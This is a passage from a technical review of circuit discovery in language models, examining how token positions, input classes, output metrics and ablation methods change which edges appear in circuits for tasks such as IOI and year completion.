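*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured how combining effects across token positions changes which edges rank highest for IOI on GPT-2 small. Letting positive and negative effects cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. Ranking edges by their largest effect at any position, rather than by their total, changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% when only the prompts changed.

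The remedy is to score each position separately and include the edges through which attention carries information between positions. For year completion, this gave circuits that had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful.

Researchers can average such scores over prompts only if they know which positions correspond. The paper matches these positions with schemas, which divide each prompt into spans by role. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, despite their different lengths. A language model can write the schema, but when it put all four digits of the starting year in one span, small circuits were less faithful than when the first two and last two digits were separate. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so a schema that labels the subject and indirect object can't cover both IOI name orders.

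### Inputs that break a circuit

A circuit's predictions can differ greatly from the model's even on prompts from the templates used to find the circuit. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for such prompts for three published circuits. They paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions on every pair.

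| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python docstrings | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Year completion | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst IOI case, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". The year-completion circuit gave the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

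This test was harsher than the original ones because it paired any clean prompt with any corrupted one, even if they mentioned different places and objects. The original pairing gave a lower average error, but the worst IOI case was still 15 standard deviations above that average. The corrupted prompt can matter as much as the clean one, since seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same corrupted prompt. A description of the inputs therefore has to cover both.

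uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that romantic objects activate components outside the IOI circuit, since a kiss or a necklace often appears in the worst cases. The ten worst cases alone are thin evidence for this. Four of them share one sentence about Erica and Justin, and another four involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, which could explain the failures just as well. Varying the names and the objects separately would help to decide.

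Faithfulness scores can be a misleading way to find the prompts on which a circuit does worst. Wu and colleagues scored circuits on single prompts and found one whose score was about 80 away from the ideal of 1 at some circuit sizes. Scores this extreme usually occurred when the model barely distinguished the clean input from the corrupted one, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. Using the raw gap between circuit and model, or the KL divergence, avoids this problem.

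Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive exactly how many inputs are needed to put an upper bound on a percentile of the error. With 1,282 independent inputs sorted by error, the value 96% of the way up is at least the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. A cruder bound needs only 299 inputs. The largest of their errors is at least the true 99th percentile with 95% probability, because the chance that all 299 fall below it is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. Neither bound limits how large the error can be on the worst input.

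A proof can cover every input in a restricted set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines an input-robust circuit as one whose output stays within a fixed distance of the model's output at every point in a continuous region, such as a small ball around each test input. For text, such a ball would contain slightly altered token embeddings, not every rewording of a prompt. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that certified components stay the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find the circuit.

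### Grouping inputs by their edges

If nobody knows in advance which prompts share a mechanism, the edge scores may help. Rai and colleagues add a grouping step before the usual search:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Compress these lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt and cluster the prompts.
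4. Find one circuit for each cluster.

The clustering doesn't use the task or variant labels, so Rai and colleagues could check the clusters against them afterwards. They also tested each cluster's circuit on individual held-out prompts, and repeated the search with random groups of the same sizes. The random groups are a necessary comparison because any division of the data will give somewhat different circuits.

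When the data mixed whole tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. On GPT-2 small, the circuits from clusters of repeated sequences were faithful on those sequences but scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts. The circuits from IOI clusters did the reverse. Circuits from random groups were faithful on both tasks, as expected from the mixing experiment.

Within a task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in both directions, all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed such a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than a random split. The method also needed the number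 of variants as an input. Without that number, it typically made about ten clusters from two or three variants.

The number of input groups can depend heavily on a cut-off. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. Linking kinds whose edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five groups. For instance, the first number was longer in one group and the second was longer in another. A cut-off of 0.4 gave a single group, and with a cut-off near 1 almost every kind formed its own group.

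The model's accuracy gives some independent support for separating addition problems where the first number is longer from those where the second is longer. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%, although the order doesn't affect the sum.

### Choosing an input class

The natural class to start with is every input that fits the behaviour's definition. For IOI, this could be any sentence in which one named person gives something to another and the recipient's name comes next. People usually want to know about this whole class, but they can't list its members, and an average over it may combine several mechanisms. The IOI studies of prompt families and token positions both narrowed the class by keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their edges describe cases where it succeeds.

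A prompt template specifies a class of inputs precisely enough for other researchers to generate the same prompts. Within a template, tokens with the same role are easy to align, and the circuits found for individual prompts are usually similar. These are good reasons to find circuits separately for each template before averaging any of them.

Wu and colleagues object that a task has endless templates, so a complete circuit for it may be unattainable. When they patched a circuit found on one prompt to make the model favour plural verbs on another, the model favoured singular verbs instead. Training models with sparse weights didn't solve the problem, because as the weights became sparser, circuits for different tasks overlapped more, as did circuits for different templates.

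The objection is convincing against claims to have found *the* circuit for a task, but it doesn't apply to claims about a stated set of templates. Each new template need not add a new class either. If circuits transfer between templates in both directions with differences no larger than the noise, as sequence-completion circuits did, researchers can group those templates into one class. They should still count templates as well as prompts when judging the evidence, because 10,000 prompts from 15 templates test only 15 ways of writing the sentence.

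Wu and colleagues also propose defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. An average over such a set would be much easier to interpret, but the claim that one circuit performs the task would then be true by definition. Researchers also couldn't tell whether a new prompt belonged to the task without tracing its circuit. Clusters of edge scores have the same drawback, so they are most useful for suggesting a rule about the text itself, such as "the indirect object comes first". A researcher can then generate new prompts by that rule and check whether the edges differ as predicted. The rule can use any property of the text, including token frequency, which Makou and colleagues examine.

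Inputs can naturally be divided by position when the same words can appear in different places, but the boundaries may not be clear. In Rai and colleagues' eight-box prompts on Qwen2.5, circuits for neighbouring positions had a Jaccard index of 0.60–0.76, and the index fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and last positions. Any line between "early" and "late" boxes would be arbitrary, so it would be better to report an edge's effect at each of the eight positions.

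## How does the output metric change which edges appear?

Two researchers can ablate the same edge on the same prompts, with the same replacement signal, and still disagree about whether it matters because they use different output metrics.

### One ablation, six numbers

Suppose a model can continue an IOI prompt with only three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "them", and gives them logits of 3, 1 and 2. Ablating an edge changes the logits to 1, −1 and 2. A token's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each token's logit. The probability of "Mary" therefore falls from 0.665 to 0.259 and that of "John" from 0.090 to 0.035, while that of "them" rises from 0.245 to 0.705.

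| Metric | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | logit(Mary) − logit(John) | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | P(Mary) | 0.665 | 0.259 |
| Log probability | ln P(Mary) | −0.41 | −1.35 |
| Probability difference | P(Mary) − P(John) | 0.575 | 0.224 |
| KL divergence | Σ P ln(P / P′) | 0 | 0.452 |
| Accuracy | 1 if "Mary" has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the KL formula, P is a token's original probability and P′ is its probability after the ablation. The three tokens contribute 0.626, 0.085 and −0.259 to the sum.

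The edge has no effect on the logit difference but a large effect on every other metric. Both results are correct because the edge helps the model produce a name but doesn't help it choose between the two names.

In the same model, ablating a second edge lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.5, and ablating a third edge raises it by 0.5.

| Edge ablated | Change in logit difference | Change in P(Mary) | KL divergence | Change in accuracy |
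|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −0.41 | 0.45 | −1 |
| Second | −0.5 | −0.12 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Third | +0.5 | +0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |

### Logit difference

The logit difference doesn't change when something raises or lowers the logits of both answers by the same amount. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, count this as an advantage. They argue that a head that boosts every name is important but isn't part of the IOI circuit. Leaving that head out is a decision about which behaviour to explain, and someone who wants to know why GPT-2 writes a name at all would need the first edge in the table.

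Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that components add vectors to the residual stream, and that the logit difference is roughly a linear function of the sum. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore always raises the logit difference by 1, whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability depends on all of them.

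A patch can also improve the logit difference by breaking the model. Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, where the model favours the wrong name. A patch that disrupts the computation and leaves all the logits equal brings the difference to 0, which looks like restoring half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits or log probabilities to see whether the right answer rose or the wrong one fell.

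Which edges appear also depends on which tokens the metric compares. When answers have several tokens, *Beyond Patching* compares only the first token of each. If the two answers were "South Korea" and "South Africa", with "South" as a token, the difference would always be zero, even if the model could distinguish the two countries.

### Probability

The same change in a logit can move the probability a lot or hardly at all. With two possible answers, adding 2 to one logit raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises a probability of 99% only to 99.9%. When the metric is probability, an edge can therefore look unimportant only because the probability is already near 100%. Log probability also changes little near 100%, though it doesn't flatten at low probabilities.

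Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of metric affects which layer a computation appears to happen in. They patched GPT-2 medium layer by layer on "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotted several metrics. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and was insensitive to other changes. A modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 produced a jump in the probability, which then saturated.

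Probabilities are still convenient when many answers are right. For verb agreement, Wu and colleagues subtract the total probability of verbs with the wrong number from the total for verbs with the right number. The equivalent logit metric sums the logits in each set, which gives a very unlikely verb the same weight as a likely one.

### KL divergence

KL divergence compares predictions over the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't require choosing right and wrong answers. Conmy and colleagues proposed it partly because leaving out components that push against the right answer can inflate a circuit's logit difference. KL divergence penalises a circuit for favouring the right answer either more or less than the full model does.

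However, KL divergence doesn't show an effect's sign. The second and third edges in the table have opposite effects on "Mary" but almost the same KL divergence. Denoising experiments can recover a kind of sign by measuring whether a patch brings the predictions closer to the clean run's, as Zhang and Nanda do. But similarity to the clean run isn't the same as support for the right answer.

KL divergence also counts changes unrelated to the task. If an edge only shifts probability between "them" and "the", it has a positive score on an IOI prompt even though the relative probability of "Mary" and "John" stays the same.

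### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first, so it misses any effect too small to change the top answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patched GPT-2 to make it prefer the wrong name. They argue that the fractional fall in the logit difference reflects a patch's success better than the share of answers it flips. If a patch lowered the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5 on every prompt, it would remove 86% of the model's preference for the right name but flip no answers.

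Using accuracy as the metric can also make one edge appear responsible for an effect that many edges produce. Suppose ten edges each add 0.35 to a logit difference of 3.5, and the model answers wrongly once the difference falls below 0.5. Ablating any one edge alone doesn't change accuracy. Ablating eight leaves a difference of 0.7, and ablating a ninth makes the answer wrong. If an algorithm deletes the edges in turn, accuracy changes only at the ninth deletion, so only that edge appears to matter.

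Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy more suitable for testing a finished circuit, where the question is whether the circuit gets the answer right.

### Making an internal feature the target

The metric can also be a quantity inside the model, such as the activation of a neuron or learned feature, or a name mover head's attention weight on the indirect object. The formula for an edge's effect stays the same, with this quantity as the metric m. The resulting graph can show how the model builds an intermediate signal, but it omits every route to the answer that bypasses that signal.

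Mueller used this approach on Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists, for instance by writing "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Marks and colleagues had built a graph of learned features for this behaviour in 2024, with a logit difference as the target. In it, they found one mechanism that copies earlier parts of the list and another that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism seemed to begin at an attention feature in layer 3 that had no incoming edges, so the graph did not show how the model determined the next item.

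Mueller changed only the target, from the logit difference to the activation of that layer-3 feature. The new graph contained features and edges absent from the original. In one chain, layer-0 features detect particular numbers, layer-1 features detect sequences of numbers in any order, and layer-2 features detect increasing sequences. In another, the first layer responds to all commas, the next only to commas in lists of numbers, and the one after that to both the commas and the items in such lists.

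The upstream edges could easily fall below the cut-off in the original graph. If the succession feature adds 0.2 to the logit difference and an upstream edge supplies a quarter of the feature's activation, that edge changes the logit difference by only about 0.05. When the metric is the feature's activation, the same edge has a 25% effect.

This evidence comes from one feature in a very small model, and Mueller labelled the upstream features by hand. The new graph also included features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the text sample more than counting. Tracing every feature this way would soon make a graph unreadable. Because causal dependence isn't transitive, an edge that affects the succession feature need not affect the predicted number.

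### Comparisons on real models

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of output metrics in 2023. They denoised one attention head of GPT-2 small at a time on 500 IOI prompts, which they corrupted by replacing the second "John" with "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Of 13 heads in five main classes of the known circuit, they detected seven using logit difference and six using probability.

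The probability metric did not detect head 11.10, which pushes against the right name. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to be detected, and head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda used three random names as the corruption, the starting probability was 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither of the two heads known to push against the right name, while the logit difference still detected both.

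The metric also changed where factual recall seemed to happen in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at different tokens of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", in windows of five layers. The summed effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With random noise as the corruption, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two metrics disagreed about which tokens mattered more.

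They recommended the logit difference and advised against probability. This advice has held up fairly well. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but they suggest computing several, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run. The MIB benchmark uses the logit difference for its faithfulness scores, as Arad and colleagues describe.

The metrics can agree on which whole circuits are better. *IBCircuit* (2026), which introduces a circuit-finding method, reports that as the number of edges fell, its IOI circuits had a higher logit difference and a lower KL divergence than those from ACDC and EAP.

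In more recent work, Wu and colleagues got infinite KL divergence values on Pythia-160M because some token probabilities rounded to zero. They left KL out of their main results, although their experiments with it led to similar conclusions.

Rounding errors can also distort the KL scores of small edges. Changing one edge usually alters the predictions very little, and the standard formula computes the tiny divergence by adding larger terms that nearly cancel, so the rounding error can exceed the result. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, found that 19–59% of KL edge scores in their GPT-2 experiments were wrong at the software's default precision. Some were negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence. The errors changed which weak edges passed a threshold but had little effect on the ranking of the strongest. Computing the divergence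 directly from the logits with a more stable formula removed almost all the errors.

### Averages and ratios

Researchers often rescale a metric to compare results across prompts or tasks. Zhang and Nanda put denoising results on the same scale as faithfulness, where 0 is the corrupted run's logit difference and 1 is the clean run's.

With many prompts, one can average first and then divide, or divide first and then average. Let c be the circuit's logit difference on a prompt and b the model's:

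ratio of averages = mean(c) / mean(b)

average of ratios = mean(c / b)

Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of averages is 4 / 4.1, or about 0.98. The average of ratios is (0.75 + 10) / 2, or about 5.4. The ratio of averages weights each prompt's ratio by the model's logit difference, so the second prompt gets about 2% of the weight, compared with half in the average of ratios.

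In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) calculated the IOI circuit's faithfulness both as a ratio of averages, as Wang and colleagues had, and as an average of ratios. The average of ratios gave substantially higher faithfulness for the same circuit under the same ablation.

Normalizing effects before averaging them, rather than after, can also change which edges enter a graph. Suppose ablating edge P lowers the metric by 1 on a prompt where the model scores 4, and has no effect on a prompt where it scores 0.2. Ablating edge R has no effect on the first prompt and lowers the metric by 0.2 on the second. The average effects are −0.5 for P and −0.1 for R, so P ranks higher. If we divide each effect by the model's score on that prompt before averaging, the averages are −0.125 for P and −0.5 for R, so R ranks higher.

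### Extreme scores on single prompts

Miller and colleagues found that some IOI prompts had faithfulness scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They worry that the circuit matches the model on average only because very high and very low scores balance out. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the extreme scores to small denominators, which arise when the full model's metric barely changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt.

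They first ruled out averaging as the main cause. They found a separate circuit for every prompt, so no circuit had to fit more than one prompt, but the scores still varied greatly. For the prompt already mentioned, one circuit's score was about 80 away from the ideal of 1, although a smaller circuit with only 31 edges had come within 0.27 of it. A poor circuit can match the model on one prompt by luck and lose the match when edges are added. To reduce this noise, Wu and colleagues gave each circuit the worst score found among circuits of its size or larger.

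They then compared these scores with the denominators. Prompts with small denominators tended to have the worst normalised scores but the smallest raw gaps between circuit and model. If the circuits had really failed on those prompts, the raw gaps should have been large too. The pattern generally held across templates for verb agreement, IOI and year completion, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, but many of the individual correlations were not statistically significant. For year completion, the raw gap first rose and then fell as the denominator grew, so they left out the upper 30% of each template's range.

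Wu and colleagues also found that the strongest edges shrink more than the others when the model's response is weak, so division is only part of the explanation. For example, the edges in a circuit might contribute 9 on one prompt and the edges outside it 1, while on a prompt with a weaker response they contribute 1.2 and 0.8. The contribution from outside the circuit falls slightly, but its share rises from 10% to 40%. A circuit of fixed size therefore captures a smaller share of the computation when the response is weaker.

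They recommend the ratio of averages. It gives little weight to prompts with small denominators and matches how most methods score edges, by averaging raw effects over prompts.

The argument is convincing for the extreme scores, but it doesn't fully answer Miller and colleagues' concern. They also found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few tiny denominators can't explain. A small raw gap can also matter. If the model scores the right name only 0.1 higher than the wrong one, a gap of 0.2 is enough to reverse the answer.

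### Thresholds and units

ACDC's threshold is an amount of KL divergence, while *Navigating by Old Maps* sets its threshold on changes in logits, so a value chosen for one has no meaning for the other. In the three-edge table, keeping only edges with absolute scores above 0.05 leaves the second and third edges under logit difference, all three under probability, and only the first under KL divergence.

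No conversion factor can fix this. The first edge has a logit-difference effect of 0 and a KL divergence of 0.45, while the second has a larger effect on the logit difference and a much smaller divergence. Even for a single kind of change, the relation isn't linear. When the changes in the logits are small,

KL ≈ ½ × variance of the logit changes

with each token weighted by its original probability. Halving every change thus cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The model's confidence matters too. Lowering the logit of "Mary" by 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.03 when its probability is 0.665, but only about 0.0015 when it is 0.99. A threshold of 0.01 would keep the edge on the first prompt and delete it on the second.

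Rescaling removes the units but creates other dependencies. *Navigating by Old Maps* divides its measure of distance between two graphs by the largest range of edge effects, because typical logits differ between tasks. One unusually strong edge can then make all other differences look small. Zhang and Nanda's rule of two standard deviations also has no units, but it missed head 11.10 when the metric was probability.

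Keeping a fixed number of edges avoids a threshold, but the metric still determines how the edges rank. In the three-edge table, the first edge ranks highest by KL divergence and lowest by logit difference.

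## How does the intervention change which edges appear?

Even with the prompts and metric fixed, an edge's effect depends on what replaces the original signal. Suppose a component outputs a = 11 on half of the prompts and a = 9 on the other half. Three later components, P, Q and R, take a as input. The table shows their outputs on a prompt where a is 11.

| Replacement for a | P: a − 10 | Q: 1 if a > 5, otherwise 0 | R: distance of a from 10 |
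|---|---|---|---|
| None (11) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| The average (10) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The value from another input (9) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

P uses the part of the signal that varies between prompts, so every replacement changes its output. Q depends only on whether the signal is above 5, which it is on every prompt, so the edge into Q has an effect only under zeros. R outputs 1 on every prompt. Swapping in the other value leaves its output at 1, but the average, which the component never produces, changes it to 0.

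### What each replacement removes

Setting a signal to zero removes everything in it, including the part that is the same on every input. However, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about its own use of zeros and, as a check, repeats its main experiments using averages instead.

The reference inputs, the prompts we average over, are part of the intervention because averaging removes only what varies across them. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts from the IOI templates with three unrelated names. At the position of "Mary", their average no longer contains "Mary", but it still contains the information that a name belongs there. Averaging over random web text would also remove much of that information, so edges that promote names in general could appear in the graph.

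Replacing a value with one from another input (resample ablation) also keeps whatever the two inputs share, but it adds the other prompt's names. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that ablation can lower performance. Deletion removes information the model needs, while spoofing gives it wrong or contradictory information.

Noise is the least precise of these replacements. Researchers usually add random numbers to the token embeddings, then run the model on the noisy embeddings to get the replacement signals. Weak noise preserves much of the original information, while strong noise can push signals far outside their usual range.

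### An edge that carries only positions

Miller and colleagues use X-Proportion, a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, to show how much depends on this choice. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

The computation uses one MLP block, which marks the characters that are "x", and one attention head, which averages these marks over the characters up to the current one. The head selects those characters by their positions, which it gets through a direct edge from the input. It uses nothing else from that edge.

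Suppose the corrupted input is z, w, w, y, x, for which the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.2. Swapping in the corrupted signal from the MLP block to the head gives exactly these outputs. Swapping in the corrupted signal on the direct edge changes nothing, because that edge carries the characters' positions, which are the same in both inputs. Setting the direct edge to zero removes the positions, and the model fails.

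This explains why ACDC did better with zeros than with swapped signals on the two compiled models mentioned earlier. Conmy and colleagues had counted an edge as correct if the model needed it when signals were replaced with zeros. Miller and colleagues made a second list of correct edges, containing those the model needs when signals are swapped. Scored against that list, ACDC and two other algorithms they had adapted to work on edges recovered both circuits perfectly using swapped signals.

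Either key can be correct, depending on how the task is defined. The direct edge belongs in the circuit if finding the positions is part of the task, but not if the task is to compute the proportion with the positions given. Averages can support either answer, because averaging separately at each position preserves the positions, while averaging over all positions removes them.

### Re-measuring the IOI circuit

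Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment on a circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. The table shows the choices in two of these studies.

| Choice | Options | IOI study's faithfulness test | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Heads, MLP blocks, neurons, features | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
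| What to replace | Components, edges, whole paths | Components | Edges |
| Replacement | Zeros, noise, average, another input's value | Average | Another input's value |
| Token positions | All, or only some | Only some | All |
| Direction | Noising or denoising | Noising | Noising |
| Where to intervene | In the circuit or outside it | Outside | Outside |

They then changed these choices and remeasured the faithfulness of Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. The published figure was 87% of the model's logit difference.

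| Change | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of components | Substantially higher |
| Use swapped values instead of averages | Lower, but not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate circuit components at every position outside the circuit's edges, or ignore positions altogether | Lower when positions are ignored |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Test prompts with the subject first instead of the indirect object | Higher |

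The circuit specifies the tokens at which each head matters, and a test that treated all positions alike consistently gave lower scores. The test that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablates edges at the specified positions. Its median score was well over 100%, probably because it also cuts routes that push against the right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that such a score would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in their circuit and might have led them to a different one.

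The reference set matters because the original average used only about seven prompts per template. An average over so few prompts still contains information about the particular names in them, and a larger set reduces this effect. A swapped value is in effect an average over one prompt, so its lower scores fit the same trend.

The score also depended on the order of averaging and varied greatly between prompts, as described earlier.

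In another test by Miller and colleagues, the choice of replacement values changed how to interpret a low score. Pythia-2.8B had to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they ablated the whole model with averages, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as guessing would. With swapped values it was never right, because the corrupted prompt always named a player of a different sport. A circuit that scored 20% would therefore be worse than guessing under averages, but better than the fully ablated model under swapped values.

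### What later studies found

The choice between averages and swapped values doesn't always change the edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) used EAP-IG to search for circuits with both. For IOI on GPT-2 small, both gave the same 20 edges. For year completion on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, averages gave 28 edges and swapped values gave 16, all of them among the 28. Taking the averages separately at each position gave 33 edges, 14 of which were among the 28.

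A circuit found with one replacement can also fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and finds the circuits using swapped values. When tested with averages instead, its circuit for completing Python documentation scored 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B but 0.00 in Llama-3.2-3B, at the same size setting. Circuits in models without the extra training were similarly sensitive to the replacement when the test ablated a comparable share of edges. Circuits that still worked when the replacement changed generally kept most of the graph, so small circuits are probably the most likely to fail.

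The choice of replacement value can affect whether circuits seem specialised. Makou and colleagues found circuits for prompts in different bands of token frequency. With swapped values, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band in every model. With averages, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zeros it disappeared. They conclude that the advantage came from the swapped signals and not from real specialisation. The evidence from zeros is weak for the larger models, because zeroing 71–95% of the edges left almost no correct answers to compare.

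When they zeroed whole components, models with at least 410 million parameters kept 35–90% accuracy, compared with at most 0.5% when they zeroed edges. In the IOI study's circuit, by contrast, ablating edges raised the score. Ablating edges cuts more routes than ablating components, which can hurt or help depending on what those routes contribute.

Later work by Rai and colleagues gives some support for the effect of name order. They used plain EAP to find four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, each from a different kind of prompt, and all four scored higher when the subject came first. But these circuits were poor, with scores between −0.47 and 0.20, and not all the EAP-IG scores given earlier follow the pattern.

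### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson wanted a replacement that measures deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's signal with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average over x in D of L( M(x, signal set to a), M(x) )

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, and the loss L measures how far the ablated model's output is from it. The constant is the same for every input, so it contains no information about any particular input. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

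By definition, no other constant has a lower loss. A random replacement chosen independently of the input can't have a lower expected loss either, because its expected loss is an average of the losses of constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra loss when the replacement is zero, an average or a randomly swapped value must therefore come from spoofing. The argument doesn't cover a corrupted prompt made from the clean one, because that prompt keeps information from the original, such as the place and the object.

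On IOI, for the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from replacing its output with zeros, 17.7% of the loss from using values from random IOI prompts, and 33.0% of the loss from using averages. The ranking of components under zeros had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from prompts with the names replaced, compared with 0.91 for optimal ablation.

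The method can also change where an effect seems to be. Li and Janson removed the subject from prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the original outputs of five attention layers at a time at the last token. When they removed the subject with noise, the best group of five layers in GPT-2 XL recovered 20.2% of the probability of the right answer. With optimal constants, the best group recovered 42.6%. Groups centred on layers 15–23 recovered 7.0% on average with noise but 1.7% with the constants. The constants concentrate the effect in fewer layers, but this may not be more accurate, since nobody knows the effect's true location.

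Optimal ablation also narrows the gap in loss between circuits found by hand and those found automatically. For IOI, the best automatic circuit of the same size as Wang and colleagues' manual circuit had a 29% lower loss under optimal ablation. Under the other replacements, smaller automatic circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the manual circuit's. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, reasoning that careful manual work probably found the important parts.

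That argument depends on how accurate the manual circuit is. Gradient descent also fits the constants to each circuit, which helps any circuit somewhat. A constant can't carry information about whether the answer is "Mary" or "John", but it can supply anything useful on every IOI prompt, such as a bias towards names. Optimal ablation is good for measuring how much a component's input-specific information matters, but it can hide a contribution that is the same for every input. It is also hard to use with ACDC or EAP, because the best constants depend on which edges are ablated.

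### How strong is the change?

Replacements also differ in strength. Ahmad and colleagues put them on one scale by comparing a prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two prompts, Δ is the partner's value minus the original, and v is the replacement, then

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The original value is at λ = 1, the midpoint m at 0 and the partner's value at −1. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is m = 3. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2 × 3 / (−4) = −1.5, which is a larger change than swapping in the partner's value. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives λ = +1.5, which exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over the whole dataset also gives a different λ for each prompt.

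Ahmad and colleagues found straight-line responses only between −1 and 1. The response levels off beyond −1, so an effect measured with zeros may not indicate how the model responds to ordinary changes in the signal.

Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's inputs by adding noise to the token embeddings at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, and searched for circuits at each. The circuits changed with the amplitude. Their overlap varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of around 0.2, possibly because noise of this strength pushes some signals past a threshold in some samples but not others.

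They recommend repeating the search at several intervention strengths and reporting how the circuit changes. This is sound advice for noise, which has no natural strength. With a corrupted prompt, the choice of words sets the strength. A researcher can still blend the clean and corrupted signals in different proportions to see whether an edge's effect grows steadily or appears suddenly.

### States the model never reaches

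An intervention can produce a combination of internal values that no real input would, even when each value occurs on real inputs. Suppose that on any real input, two components both output 0 or both output 1, and a later component outputs five times the absolute difference between their outputs. The later component then always outputs 0 on real inputs. Patching one of the two edges with a different value, taken from another input, makes it output 5, so the edge seems important for a computation the model never performs on real inputs.

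*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a model's signals fill a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one signal with the second coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. The same problem arises for almost any shape. The paper also tests three common kinds of intervention on real models, and all three moved signals away from their natural distribution.

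Leaving that distribution is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but misleading if the change activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In their example, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to an input from class B. The network then answers A, as hoped. But the addition has moved one coordinate to −0.5, although that coordinate is never negative on real inputs, and this activates a unit that is inactive on every real input. The result therefore does not show how the network normally recognises class A.

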